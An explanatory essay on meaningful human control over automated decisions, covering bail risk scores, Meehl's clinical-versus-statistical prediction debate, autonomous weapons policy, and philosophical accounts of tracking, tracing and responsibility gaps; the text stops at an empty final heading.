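# Meaningful human control over automated decisions and what human overseers do not know

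## People who oversee automated decisions, and what they can and cannot know

In human oversight of automated decisions, software recommends or takes an action and a person keeps the power to change it. Courts, hospitals, welfare offices, armies and companies all use it. For example, a judge reads a risk score before setting bail, and a radiologist looks at a scan on which software has already circled a shadow. The overseer is the person whose job is to check the system's output and who can, at least formally, change it. An override is a decision by the overseer that departs from the system's recommendation. A person can monitor a system without controlling it, so "meaningful human control" means control by people that is good enough to prevent unacceptable harm and to keep someone responsible.

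Whether overrides help depends largely on what the overseer knows and does not know. The overseer may know facts that the software does not use, but the software may be based on far more past cases than any person could remember. The overseer may also not know where the software tends to fail, even when the people who sold or installed it do.

### One defendant, from record search to bail

Police in an American county arrest a man, and a judge must decide whether to release him until his trial. The law presumes him innocent, so jail should be the exception. According to *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020), the judge at this first hearing ordinarily weighs the risk that the man will miss a court date and the risk that he will commit a new crime, along with other concerns that vary by state. In dozens of places the judge also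 receives the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a scoring tool built with funding from the philanthropy Arnold Ventures.

A court employee first looks up nine facts: the man's age, whether the present charge is violent, whether he had another charge pending, his earlier misdemeanour, felony and violent convictions, his missed court dates in the past two years and before that, and any past sentence to incarceration. Race, ethnicity and geography are not factors, according to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016).

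The tool adds up points for these facts to produce its scores. *How the PSA Works*, a guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research (APPR), which trains courts in using the tool, explains the steps. The more strongly a fact is related to an outcome, the more points it carries. Four of the facts feed a score for failure to appear in court, seven feed a score for a new arrest, and five feed a score for a new violent arrest. The first two totals are converted to scales from 1 to 6, and the last to a "violence flag" that is either present or absent. Researchers chose the facts by analysing about 750,000 cases from roughly 300 jurisdictions, according to APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment*. A score is therefore a prediction based on how people with similar records behaved after release, and it does not recommend any action.

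Local officials turn predictions into actions by drawing up a table of thresholds, the values at which the proposed treatment changes. In the City of New Orleans' *New Orleans Public Safety Assessment Model*, a failure-to-appear score of 1 always gives risk level 1, and a score of 6 always gives level 5. A score of 5 gives a level from 3 to 5, depending on the new-arrest score, and a violence flag adds one level. The scoring formula is the same everywhere, but the tables differ according to what Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, describe as a jurisdiction's resources and its tolerance for misbehaviour. Two men with identical records can therefore face different treatment in neighbouring counties without anyone having made a mistake, because one county accepts more missed court dates in order to jail fewer people who would have come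 back anyway.

The table yields the recommendation, which is the action the system proposes in this case. In Dane County, Wisconsin, where Imai, Ben-Michael and their colleagues ran a trial, the recommendation was either cash bail or a "signature bond", a signed promise to return. Not every version of the tool works this way. APPR (2022) tells courts that the table should never include detention or financial conditions, and stresses that the assessment itself is not a recommendation to release or detain.

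The judge in Dane County could then accept, modify or ignore the recommendation. She might override it because she thinks this man is a better risk than his record suggests, because she accepts the prediction but finds the county's threshold too strict, or because she doubts that bail would help. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Triage Score* that a risk score estimates what would happen without an intervention, so it doesn't measure what the intervention would change. Some defendants would stay out of trouble with or without cash bail, some would reoffend either way, and cash bail would make things worse for some. Only the first reason for overriding is a belief that the prediction is wrong for this man, but a count of overrides doesn't distinguish between the reasons.

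### Approving, watching and setting up

The judge has to approve each decision before it takes effect. Other overseers watch a system that acts by itself and step in when something looks wrong, as the driver of a self-steering car does on a motorway. Others only set the system's limits, switch it on and leave the individual cases to it. A British minister offered this last arrangement as reassurance in a House of Commons debate in June 2013, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Lethal Autonomous Robotics* (2013). He said that some defensive weapons could run in automatic mode, but that a person always set the parameters. Two months earlier, *Killer Robots* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, had rejected that standard. It argued that every weapon has someone who sets parameters for its mission, and that this "alone is clearly not sufficient human control".

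A person who approves every case may still lack meaningful control. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2016), Richard Moyes of Article 36 and Heather Roff took as a premise that a person who presses a "fire" button when a computer indicates it, without understanding what is going on, has no substantive control of the weapon.

Military writers often describe the person who approves a decision as "in the loop" and the person who watches as "on the loop." Roff came to think this vocabulary did harm. In 2024, in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion*, she argued that control over weapons consists of rules and processes that people create, and that nobody has ever physically controlled a weapon after releasing it, from slings to nuclear missiles. Much the same holds for bail, where the officials who draw up a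 county's table shape thousands of decisions, compared with one at a time for the judge at the hearing.

The labels are still useful for distinguishing what each person is in a position to know. A judge has the case in front of her, while a driver must first notice that a decision is needed and may have only a second or two to do so. Whoever sets the system's limits knows nothing about the individuals it will apply them to, but may know better than anyone how often the system goes wrong.

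### The information gap

Roff and Moyes held that a user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, the technology, and the context in which it will operate. Overseers rarely have all of this information. The information gap is the difference between what the overseer knows and what the system uses or computes, and each has information the other lacks.

Overseers sometimes know facts that the algorithm does not use. For example, a driver may see that the street her navigation app has chosen is full of market stalls. In court, APPR lists several things a judge may learn that the PSA leaves out, including the strength of the evidence, family ties, work, housing, mental health and the arguments of both lawyers. Such facts are private information if they help to predict the outcome, but much of what a judge notices may not.

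Much of the rest is already in the score, because the PSA uses the same criminal history that judges normally consider. This shared information is the information overlap. If a judge sees a high score, then reads about the missed court dates that produced it and becomes even stricter, the judge has counted the same evidence twice. This mistake is known as correlation neglect.

How much private information an overseer has also depends on the procedure. In Dane County the judge held a live hearing, with a police affidavit and sometimes a defence lawyer's account of the man's job and family. In the Utah courts that Imai, Shin and colleagues studied, judges made the first decision from files alone. They saw the charges, a paragraph or two from the arresting officer, the results of any record search they chose to run and, in some cases, the PSA. By the trials' counts, Utah judges who saw the recommendation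 departed from it in about half of cases, compared with about a quarter in Dane County. The comparison is rough because the two sets of recommendations differed, but it suggests that frequent overrides are not a reliable sign of a well-informed overseer.

The system also computes things that the overseer cannot inspect. When a bank's fraud filter blocks a card, the employee who takes the customer's call sees a red flag on her screen, but she cannot see what triggered it, how many such flags turn out to be false, or whether the filter's training data included many customers who, like this one, had just moved abroad. The PSA is about as open as such tools get. Its point system is public, and a judge could redo the sum by hand. But a judge cannot tell from a score of 4 how often people with that score miss court in her county. To find out, the county has to test the tool against local results,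 and APPR's guidance allows a court that cannot do so beforehand to use the PSA for a year first.

Unfamiliar cases are harder to spot. Utah's software could not read certain records from other states, so the courts there produced no PSA for people who had them. This was the safe choice, because a score based only on the readable records would have looked like any other, and a man with a long criminal history in Nevada might have been scored as a first offender.

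Finally, overseers may not know things that the maker or employer knows but has not passed on. Suppose a hospital buys an alarm that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. The manufacturer's tests found that it misses more cases among patients on a common drug. The ward's managers, tired of false alarms, have since raised the threshold. The night nurse knows neither fact, so when the alarm stays silent, she assumes the patient does not have sepsis. Unlike the bank employee's trouble with the filter, this part of the gap could be closed with a single page of instructions, because somebody already has the answer. Reasons for not writing that page include commercial secrecy and, in armies, classification. Roff and Moyes named both as obstacles to public discussion of autonomous weapons.

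### Meehl's broken leg

Psychologists were arguing about whether experts should override formulas long before courts bought software. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the American psychologist Paul Meehl compared two ways of combining information about a person. In clinical prediction, an expert weighs the facts in his head. In statistical prediction, a formula combines them, and anyone who applies it gets the same answer. Meehl found about twenty studies that had tried both, and in every one the formula did as well as the expert or better. Grove (2005), in *Clinical versus statistical prediction*, lists first among Meehl's contributions that he made this comparison a central question in applied psychology. Later work found much the same. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a preface Meehl added in 1996, by which time a review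 had covered 136 studies, no more than 5 percent of which favoured the clinician.

Many clinicians objected to the comparison because a patient is an individual and a formula describes groups. Meehl quoted the psychologist Gordon Allport, who called it a fallacy to reason that because 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, this delinquent has an 80 percent chance of doing so. But someone who decides hundreds of such cases will make fewer mistakes by following the frequencies than by guessing, unless they know something more about the case at hand.

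Meehl's best-known example shows what an overseer might know that a formula does not. A formula gives a high probability that a certain man will go to the cinema tonight, but an observer knows that he has just broken his leg. The observer should throw out the prediction, and no defender of formulas would disagree. The formula leaves out broken legs because too few appear in the data for anyone to estimate their effect, and the list of comparably rare events has no end. The example is persuasive because the fact is certain and its effect overwhelming. A judge cannot be certain that a defendant is sorry, and remorse does not settle what the defendant will do next.

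Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl warned in their 1989 article *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* that experts who are free to override a formula find too many exceptions like the broken leg, so their harmful corrections outnumber the helpful ones. Suppose a formula gives the right yes-or-no answer in 80 of 100 cases, and an overseer reverses it in 20. If she picks those 20 no better than at random, she will on average spoil 16 right answers and correct 4 wrong ones, lowering accuracy from 80 percent to 68. To break even, she must pick cases that the formula got wrong half the time, although only a fifth of all cases are wrong. An overseer can also fail by accepting the output instead of checking it herself, which researchers call automation bias.

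Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993) extended the debate to criminal justice in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*. They begin with parole in Pennsylvania, where a prisoner's case passed from prison staff to an analyst and then to an interviewer, each adding a judgment. Most of the studies behind the warning, though, compared an expert with a formula. They did not test an expert who sees the formula's answer and rarely overrides it, and in 1989 the same three authors allowed that such an expert might do better than an expert or a formula alone.

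### A phrase from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" has a separate origin, in the debate over autonomous weapons. In an April 2013 paper, Article 36 asked the British government to commit to such control over individual attacks, which would require adequate information about the target and its surroundings, a positive action by a human operator, and accountability for those who assess the information and carry out the attack. The same year, the UN rapporteur Christof Heyns called on states to keep "meaningful control over weapons of war", as IBTimes UK's *UK Stance on Autonomous Killer Robots is 'Meaningless' says Campaign Group* reported. Roff recalls that Moyes, who coined "meaningful human control", privately called it a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate, and its meaning has remained loose. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz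 and Scharre, 2015) asked for informed and conscious decisions, enough information to ensure that an attack is lawful, and a tested weapon used by trained people. Holland Michel (2026), in *Outdated language obscures the risks of autonomous weapons*, objects that people still use the phrase for anything from a hand on the trigger to an engineer's choices during development. In November 2026, three days before a UN conference in Geneva closed, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) urged states to preserve such control in its statement *Autonomous weapons* (2026). The conference ended without a mandate to negotiate a treaty and with two more years of drafting, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026). By then the phrase had long been used outside warfare. Scholars apply it to reoffending scores, medical decisions and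 social services, and philosophers have redefined it using two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking concerns a system's response to human reasons, and tracing concerns the presence of someone who understands the system.

Meehl wanted to know whether a person's judgment adds accuracy, while Article 36 wanted someone who could answer for an attack. An overseer can meet one demand and fail the other. A judge who signs every recommendation unread is someone the public can blame, but she doesn't change the decisions. A benefits officer with good hunches may correct many errors, yet know so little about the software that blaming her for the ones she misses would be unfair. Anyone who creates such a post therefore has to find out both whether adding this person improves decisions and whether it keeps someone responsible.

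## The philosophy of meaningful human control: tracking and tracing

Philosophers took up meaningful human control largely because they worried about blame. If the person overseeing a machine can neither predict nor prevent what it does, it seems unfair to blame that person for the harm it causes, and there may be nobody else to blame. When nobody meets the conditions for being morally responsible for a harm, philosophers call this a responsibility gap.

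### The responsibility gap argument

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the ordinary practice of holding the people who make or operate a machine responsible for what it does. A driver is responsible for where a car goes when it behaves as its manual describes. But if the brakes fail without warning, most people excuse the driver, who had no control over the car, and hold the manufacturer or the garage responsible. Both judgments assume that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they control it, which includes being able to predict how it will behave.

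Matthias added that neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns can foresee what it will do, even in principle. The behaviour of a neural network, for example, depends on its training examples and, if it keeps learning, on what it encounters in use. If the machine cannot bear blame either, nobody is responsible when it causes harm. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias thought unrealistic, or face this responsibility gap.

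In 2007 the philosopher Robert Sparrow applied similar reasoning to weapons that select their own targets. He rejected blaming the programmers, who did not choose the target; the commanding officer, whose orders did not settle it; or the machine, which nobody can meaningfully punish. He added that fighting a war justly requires someone who can fairly answer for the deaths, and concluded that armies should not use such weapons. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, call this response fatalism.

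The premise about prediction is the easiest to doubt. A hospital may be unable to predict which scans its software will misread, yet know from tests that it misreads about three in a hundred. People already answer for risks that they know only as rates. A company that sells ladders cannot predict which one will break, but it is responsible for selling a model that breaks often. People may likewise know a learning machine's error rate without being able to predict its individual outputs, so it matters how much knowledge and control a person needs to be responsible.

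### Guidance control

In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) describe a kind of control that people can have over a machine without steering its every action. They model it on the debate on free will, where philosophers ask how much control people need over their own actions to be responsible for them. Libertarians believe that responsibility depends on a special human power to escape outside causes. On that view, responsibility would seem to disappear whenever a person hands a decision to a machine. Compatibilists hold that people can be responsible even if everything they do has a cause, provided that they have the right kind of control. Their view allows some of those causes to run through a machine.

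They borrowed the theory that John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza published in 1998. According to Fischer and Ravizza, a person is responsible for an action if she has "guidance control" over it, which depends on the mechanism that produced the action, such as ordinary deliberation or a phobia. The mechanism must be moderately responsive to reasons, meaning that a person acting from it would recognise good reasons in a wide range of situations and act on them in at least some. Someone with agoraphobia may see an injured man in the street, know that she ought to help him, and still be unable to leave the house. Her phobia would keep her indoors however strong the reason to go out, so she is less to blame than a neighbour who did not bother to help.

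The mechanism must also be the person's own. She must believe, on the basis of her evidence, that her choices affect the world and that other people may fairly praise or blame her for the effects. A brainwashed assassin may respond skilfully to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. By contrast, someone who tosses a coin to settle an important matter has knowingly adopted it as her way of deciding, so she cannot blame the coin for the result.

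Fischer and Ravizza were thinking of mechanisms inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended the idea to mechanisms that include software, equipment and other people. If an officer attacks with a drone, the drone's software is part of the mechanism through which the officer acts. One can then ask whether the whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anybody.

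### Nozick's conditions for knowledge

To say what "responding" involves, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned to the philosopher Robert Nozick, who had proposed a definition of knowledge in 1981. They illustrate it with a tennis match. A man watches Roger Federer serve for the match against Rafael Nadal in the Wimbledon final, switches off the television and concludes that Federer is the champion. In fact rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Play later resumed and Federer won. The man's belief is true, and he had good grounds for it, but he does not know that Federer won. Nozick's definition explains why. A person S knows a proposition p if:

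1. p is true.
2. S believes p.
3. If p were false, S would not believe p.
4. If p were true, S would believe p.

The viewer's belief fails condition 3, because the recording would have convinced him even if Federer had lost. Nozick said that beliefs that meet the last two conditions "track" the truth, as the mercury in a thermometer tracks the temperature.

Nozick's conditions apply to machines too. A targeting system tracks the presence of children if it would report children whenever they were at the target and would not report them when they were absent. Engineers measure something similar with the rates of missed detections and false alarms. But a test measures those rates only in the situations it includes, while his conditions also cover situations that could have arisen but did not. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not expect perfection. A system that works with probabilities can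 meet the conditions, but someone has to decide how reliable it must be for its purpose.

### The tracking condition and the snow

Tracking, the first of their two conditions for meaningful human control, requires a system to respond to both the relevant facts and the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. If a commander would call off an attack because children were present, the weapon must detect the children and hold its fire because of them. The people behind a system include its designers, the legislators who regulate it and the officials who set its rules, as well as its operators.

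Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's clearest example of a system that fails tracking comes from image recognition. A program learns from labelled photographs to tell wolves from huskies, and then classifies new photographs without a mistake. But most of the wolves in the photographs stood in snow and the huskies did not, and the program has learned to detect the snow. It would label a husky in the snow as a wolf. The program fails tracking, even though it classified every photograph correctly, because its labels depend on the snow rather than the animal.

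The accuracy record does not reveal the fault to an overseer. If she saw only the record, she would have no reason to override the program, and would do well to accept its answers as long as new photographs resembled the old ones. Knowing about the snow would allow her to step in when a picture shows a husky in snow or a wolf on grass. A general warning that the program sometimes makes mistakes would not help her much, since it would not tell her which answers to check.

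### The tracing condition

A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may be unable to control the car at that moment. People still blame him because he chose to drink knowing he would drive. His responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody had secretly drugged his tea, responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same idea to systems that many people build and use. They discuss an airliner pilot whose collision avoidance system can swerve the aircraft out of danger. The pilot normally defers to the system in an emergency but can override it. Before taking off, she ought to check that the equipment will let her do her duty, or have someone else check it. If she neglects this and later cannot prevent a collision, her responsibility traces back to the missed check. But she also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics,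 and if one of them failed, responsibility may trace back to that person. Designers therefore also have a duty to build the system so that a user can find out whether it will let her do what she ought to do.

The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand, or be in a position to understand, that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. "In a position to understand" is a loose standard. An overseer might formally satisfy it just by having a four-hundred-page manual on her shelf. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven seem to want more, since they call for training, licensing and psychological research into what users can actually do when they have to intervene.

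### Absent operators, bad ends and divided knowledge

Under these conditions, nobody has to be present when the machine acts. Some critics of autonomous weapons, such as Peter Asaro, believe that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. Roorda argued in 2016 that commanders keep control without such a decision if they properly follow NATO's procedures for choosing targets and weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control can be far from the machine's action in space and time. For example, planners can increase human control over self-driving cars by giving them separate lanes, where they never meet the cyclists they respond badly to.

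Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven disagree with Roorda that existing military procedures are enough. They cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, of what a general would need to consider before using an autonomous drone. The list includes whether the weapon can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could tamper with its software, and how well its operators are trained. Requiring generals to weigh all this does not make them able to do so. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concluded that the robots of 2018 would be outside meaningful human control if left to start attacks without supervision on an unpredictable battlefield.

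A system can also be under control while it serves bad ends. Suppose a commander knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. The weapon does what she wants, and she understands both the weapon and her own responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that this attack meets both conditions. It is a crime, and the commander clearly committed it. They regard control as necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally acceptable.

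This verdict is hard to reconcile with their view of other weapons. They say that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition because they cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires, but the commander's weapon cannot follow it either. It passes only because they treat the commander's goal as the relevant reason. Whether a system counts as under control can therefore depend on whose reasons an assessor considers relevant, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that people may disagree about this.

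Finally, control can fail even when everyone means well and someone knows everything that matters. Suppose a weapon's programmers understand its limits well but do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume commanders will make the moral decisions. The commanders accept that responsibility but have too little training and overrate the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven call this a responsibility gap, because no single person has both the understanding and the sense of responsibility. The night nurse who relies on the sepsis alarm is in much the same position as the commanders, and a stricter legal duty would not help her notice the cases it misses.

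### Which reasons should count

Herman Veluwenkamp argued in 2022 that the tracking condition is ambiguous, because "reason" has two meanings. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is whatever moves a person to act, usually a belief together with a desire. A woman who wrongly believes it will rain has a motivating reason to take an umbrella, but no normative one.

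Most writers on the subject had assumed that systems should track people's intentions and plans, which are close to motivating reasons. Veluwenkamp replied that this does not fit the theory of guidance control. Drug addicts act on motivating reasons, since they crave the drug and believe that taking it will satisfy the craving, but they lack control because they cannot respond to the good reasons for stopping. By the same logic, a system that tracked its user's beliefs would reproduce her mistakes. If a judge wrongly thinks that defendants from one neighbourhood tend to flee, a bail tool that tracked her belief would also overestimate their flight risk.

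Veluwenkamp's reading creates a problem for those defenders of the account who had used tracking to identify who is responsible. On their view, a driver would be responsible for a car to the extent that it follows the driver's intentions. But many moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, hold that moral reasons are the same for everyone. If the fact that braking would save a life is a reason for the driver, it is equally a reason for the designer, so the car's response to it does not show which of them is responsible. Of the solutions he considers, Veluwenkamp prefers to let tracing alone determine who is responsible. This seems right, and the account loses little, because tracking would still concern how well a system responds to facts and good reasons.

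Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, doubts that systems should track only good reasons. He imagines a gambling addict who tells her self-driving car to take her to a casino, where she will lose her child's college fund. Her decision is terrible, but it is not obvious that a car should refuse to take an adult where she wants to go. Refusing a passenger who wants to drive over a neighbour's flower bed out of revenge seems quite different. One proposal is to set the moral limits of a system's operation in advance. For example, the car could be designed never to consider the passenger's reasons for the trip and never to drive on lawns except in an emergency.

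In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed sorting reasons by how closely they influence the system's behaviour. When a car turns right, the driver's intention to turn is a "proximal" reason. Her plan to get home safely is more "distal", and traffic law is more distal still. Distal reasons tend to be more complex and further from the action in time, and they usually affect the behaviour through more proximal ones. A designer could then give the car a simple rule: follow the most proximal reason that does not conflict with a more distal one. In one of their examples, Lucy switches off the autopilot and drives home through fog. The car lets her steer until she approaches a wreck she has not seen, then swerves around it because her wish to steer now conflicts with her wish to arrive alive.

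They also applied the scale to a real accident. In 2016 the driver of a Tesla died when the car, in its "autopilot" mode, failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road. The car responded to the driver's proximal intentions, in that it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also intended to arrive safely, and the car could not detect the lorry or that he was in no position to take over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio concluded that more automation can sometimes mean more human control. A car that had detected the driver's inattention and pulled over would have served his intentions better than one that waited for him to act.

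### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski's main objection is that reasons often fail to single out one best action, which he calls underdetermination. He takes an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which a person must choose between becoming a lawyer and becoming a clarinettist. Perhaps neither career is better, but they are not exactly equal either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would settle the choice, and for many people it would not. The two careers are good in different ways, and there is no common unit for measuring them.

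Decisions with higher stakes can have the same structure. Kozlovski describes an officer who must respond to a mutiny by soldiers with unpaid wages and poor conditions. The officer can negotiate or punish, and has to weigh justice against speed, and deterrence against reconciliation. A programmer could give each consideration a number and let the computer find the highest total, but Kozlovski thinks this would be absurd because the numbers would not represent anything. He objects to the scale of proximal and distal reasons on the same grounds, because he thinks it requires a value for each reason.

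This reading of the scale is partly unfair. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio say that only the relative position of reasons matters, and a designer can put reasons in order without measuring them. But the order shows only how close each reason is to the action, not how much weight it should have, and two reasons at the same distance can conflict. The rule that distal reasons take priority is also a moral choice. It favours safety and law over individual freedom, and Mecacci and Santoni de Sio acknowledge that other designers could choose differently.

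Defenders of tracking have a better reply in the theory of guidance control, because Fischer and Ravizza never required a mechanism to find the single best action. A person who picks law over the clarinet is responding to reasons as long as she would have refused a third career that was clearly worse. A system could likewise track reasons by staying within the acceptable options. Kozlovski's objection is then stronger against tracing. He considers a system that recommends giving an organ to patient A when the reasons supported patient B just as well. A doctor who has to justify the choice cannot simply cite A's age or general health, because other factors favoured B. She needs to know which trade-off the designers built into the system, but she may never learn that they built one in.

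Kozlovski discusses ways of deciding such cases. Designers might pick one precise definition of the goal from several reasonable ones. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, a person might commit herself to one option and so make it the right one for her. Some writers would have the system make no recommendation, but that would make it much less useful if such cases are common. Underdetermination also complicates research on overrides. If both patients were acceptable choices, a doctor who overrides the system and chooses B has neither corrected an error nor made one, so a study that scores every override as right or wrong would misdescribe what she did.

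### Weapons without a human present

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accepted that people might control a weapon without watching it. Wood (2026) goes further and defends some "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or stop after launch. He objects to the demand that a person control each individual attack, which he considers a disguised ban. Taken literally, the demand would rule out defensive systems that have shot down missiles for decades, because no human can react fast enough to approve each shot.

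In Wood's view, people exercise control by setting limits beforehand. He imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibrations to find its targets. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm vehicles. A competent user would keep it away from building sites, and might send it into farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home and the enemy's tanks are still deployed. She could also require a match from several sensors before it fires, or add a camera where more kinds of vehicle are present. The hardware also limits what the weapon can attack, since one with a range of five miles cannot reach a city fifty miles away.

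Wood also argues that the tracking condition is too strict, using a thermostat as his example. He sets the one in his office to 72 degrees Fahrenheit, and it keeps the room at that temperature. Suppose a colleague is coming to a meeting and has a medical condition that will make him ill if the room is cold. This gives Wood a moral reason to raise the temperature, but the thermostat does not respond to that reason. Wood thinks he still controls the thermostat perfectly well, and that if he forgets about his colleague, he is at fault.

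Wood's thermostat example is less damaging if the "system" includes the person, as Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven intend. Wood and his thermostat can respond to the colleague's illness because Wood can turn the dial. He anticipates a similar objection and supposes that he can adjust the thermostat only in the early morning. The arrangement then stops responding to new reasons for the rest of the day, which matters little in an office but may matter a great deal in a war. A user who launches an off-the-loop weapon can act on everything she knows up to that moment. If a school bus then breaks down beside the tanks, nobody who learns of it can change the attack. Wood replies that circumstances can also change while a bullet is in the air, but he accepts that a longer delay calls for more precautions. The length of the delay determines how useful an overseer's later knowledge could have been.

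The two views are closer on what users have to know. Wood says that launching a weapon is not enough for control, because the user must also be competent enough to foresee roughly what it will do. Someone who used the wolf program without knowing about the snow would fail both Wood's test and the tracking condition. Wood's defence assumes that users try to obey the law, and it excludes weapons that go on learning after launch. He argues only that a lack of human control is not an objection to all autonomous weapons, and does not claim that armies ought to have them.

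Wood is more worried about some systems that keep a person in the loop. He distinguishes "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, from "will-offloading" systems, which lead people to give up deciding. The user of the anti-tank weapon has to think about the whole operation before she launches it. An analyst who receives a list of recommended targets sees the machine's answer first, and may come to approve whatever is on the list. Wood concludes that the analyst can have less control than the user of an unsupervised weapon, even though the analyst approves every strike. His conclusion depends on how often people defer to such lists, which experiments would have to measure. He accepts that design and training can make a large difference.

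### Responsibility gaps or control gaps

Other critics question whether responsibility gaps exist at all. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* that they do not. In their later article, Veluwenkamp and Hindriks define a responsibility gap as a case in which a machine or an organisation did something for which blame is fitting, although no human being can be blamed for it. They believe that this never happens with machines. Either the harm was an accident and no blame is fitting, or blame falls indirectly on designers, manufacturers or regulators who could have prevented the harm earlier, much as a drunk driver is blamed for what he did while sober.

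They would probably treat the programmers and commanders in the example above this way. The programmers could have explained the weapon's limits, and the commanders could have insisted on training before using it. If either group should have known better, someone is to blame after all. If neither could reasonably have known, the harm was a tragic accident.

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks think the real problem is a "control gap", a difference between the causal control that an agent exercises and the moral control that it ought to have or imitate. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A delivery robot that moves quickly along pavements but cannot recognise a blind person's cane has a control gap on its first day, before it has caused any harm for which someone could be blamed. They propose a duty to close such gaps until the remaining risk is morally acceptable.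 Meaningful human control is one way to do this. The others are safety engineering, social control, and making the machine capable of moral agency.

This moves attention from finding a culprit afterwards to preventing the harm. That is an improvement, but less of a departure than it may seem, because Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also say that tracing is meant to ensure that someone is able and motivated to prevent harm, not only to find someone to blame. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) rejects attempts to dismiss the gap as a false problem and distinguishes gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. An official may be unable to explain to a citizen why a computer refused her benefits, even if everyone agrees that the software company is to blame. Arguing that someone is always to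 blame does not remove that gap. In *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025), Veluwenkamp himself divides the old concept into epistemic responsibility gaps, which concern knowing who is responsible, and control misalignments.

### What the control is for

Some of these disagreements arise because the phrase "meaningful human control" covers so much. Wood notes that each of its words can be analysed separately. "Meaningful" may describe the control, or it may describe the human, as when software for reading X-rays needs a radiologist and not just any adult. The human may be a designer, an operator, a government or someone whom the system affects. For example, a cyclist who catches a driver's eye at a junction has some control over what happens next, but loses it when the car drives itself. People may also want control over a system's training data, its inputs, its outputs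 or where people may use it.

Davidovic (2025) argues in *Rethinking human roles in AI warfare* that policies for military AI need a careful classification of the ways humans can exert control. In earlier work, she distinguished five purposes of human control and argued that each calls for different institutions. The first is safety and precision. If a county keeps a judge in bail decisions for this purpose, evidence about outcomes should determine at which stage the judge is involved and what the judge may change. The judge may not need a full explanation of the risk score, but does need to know when not to trust it.

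If the purpose is responsibility, the county has more freedom about where to put the person. It could assign responsibility to the officials who chose the tool, provided that the assignment is clear and the officials know enough to have justified beliefs about the tool. Accountability can require less, since it may be enough to find out why the system gave one answer and not another, and software can sometimes explain that. A third purpose is to respect human dignity, on the view that it is wrong to leave certain decisions about a person to a machine. A human must then make the final decision, however accurate the machine is.

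Davidovic's fourth purpose is democratic engagement and consent. For this purpose, defendants and the public most need information, so that they can challenge a score or object to the use of the tool. The fifth is the stability of institutions, for which the appearance of control may be enough. A self-driving car might keep a back-up driver because pedestrians trust it more with one, even if the driver makes no difference to safety.

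These purposes can conflict. Suppose a trial showed that the judge's overrides led to more missed court dates and more needless detention than the recommendations alone would have. If she is there for safety, the county should limit her power to override or give her better information. If she is there for the sake of dignity, the county may have to accept the worse results.

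## What an overseer must know to be responsible and effective

Philosophers usually hold that a person can be praised or blamed for an action only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about it, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018). The knowledge requirement is called the epistemic condition. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built their account mainly on control, but an information gap between overseer and system bears more directly on the epistemic condition.

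In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) hold that a person meets the knowledge condition for responsibility only if she is in a position to know her action "under relevant descriptions". Suppose a woman flips a switch to turn on a light and, through circumstances nobody could have foreseen, electrocutes her neighbour. Turning on the light and electrocuting the neighbour are the same action under different descriptions. She is responsible for turning on the light, but not directly for the electrocution, because she could not have known that she was electrocuting anyone.

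An overseer can meet this condition without being certain. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility*, many writers require only true belief, partly because someone who believes she is doing wrong is not excused by the fact that she did not strictly know it. By the same reasoning, an overseer who believed that her software was biased and used it anyway would not be excused by the fact that nobody had proved the bias.

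### Herbert and April

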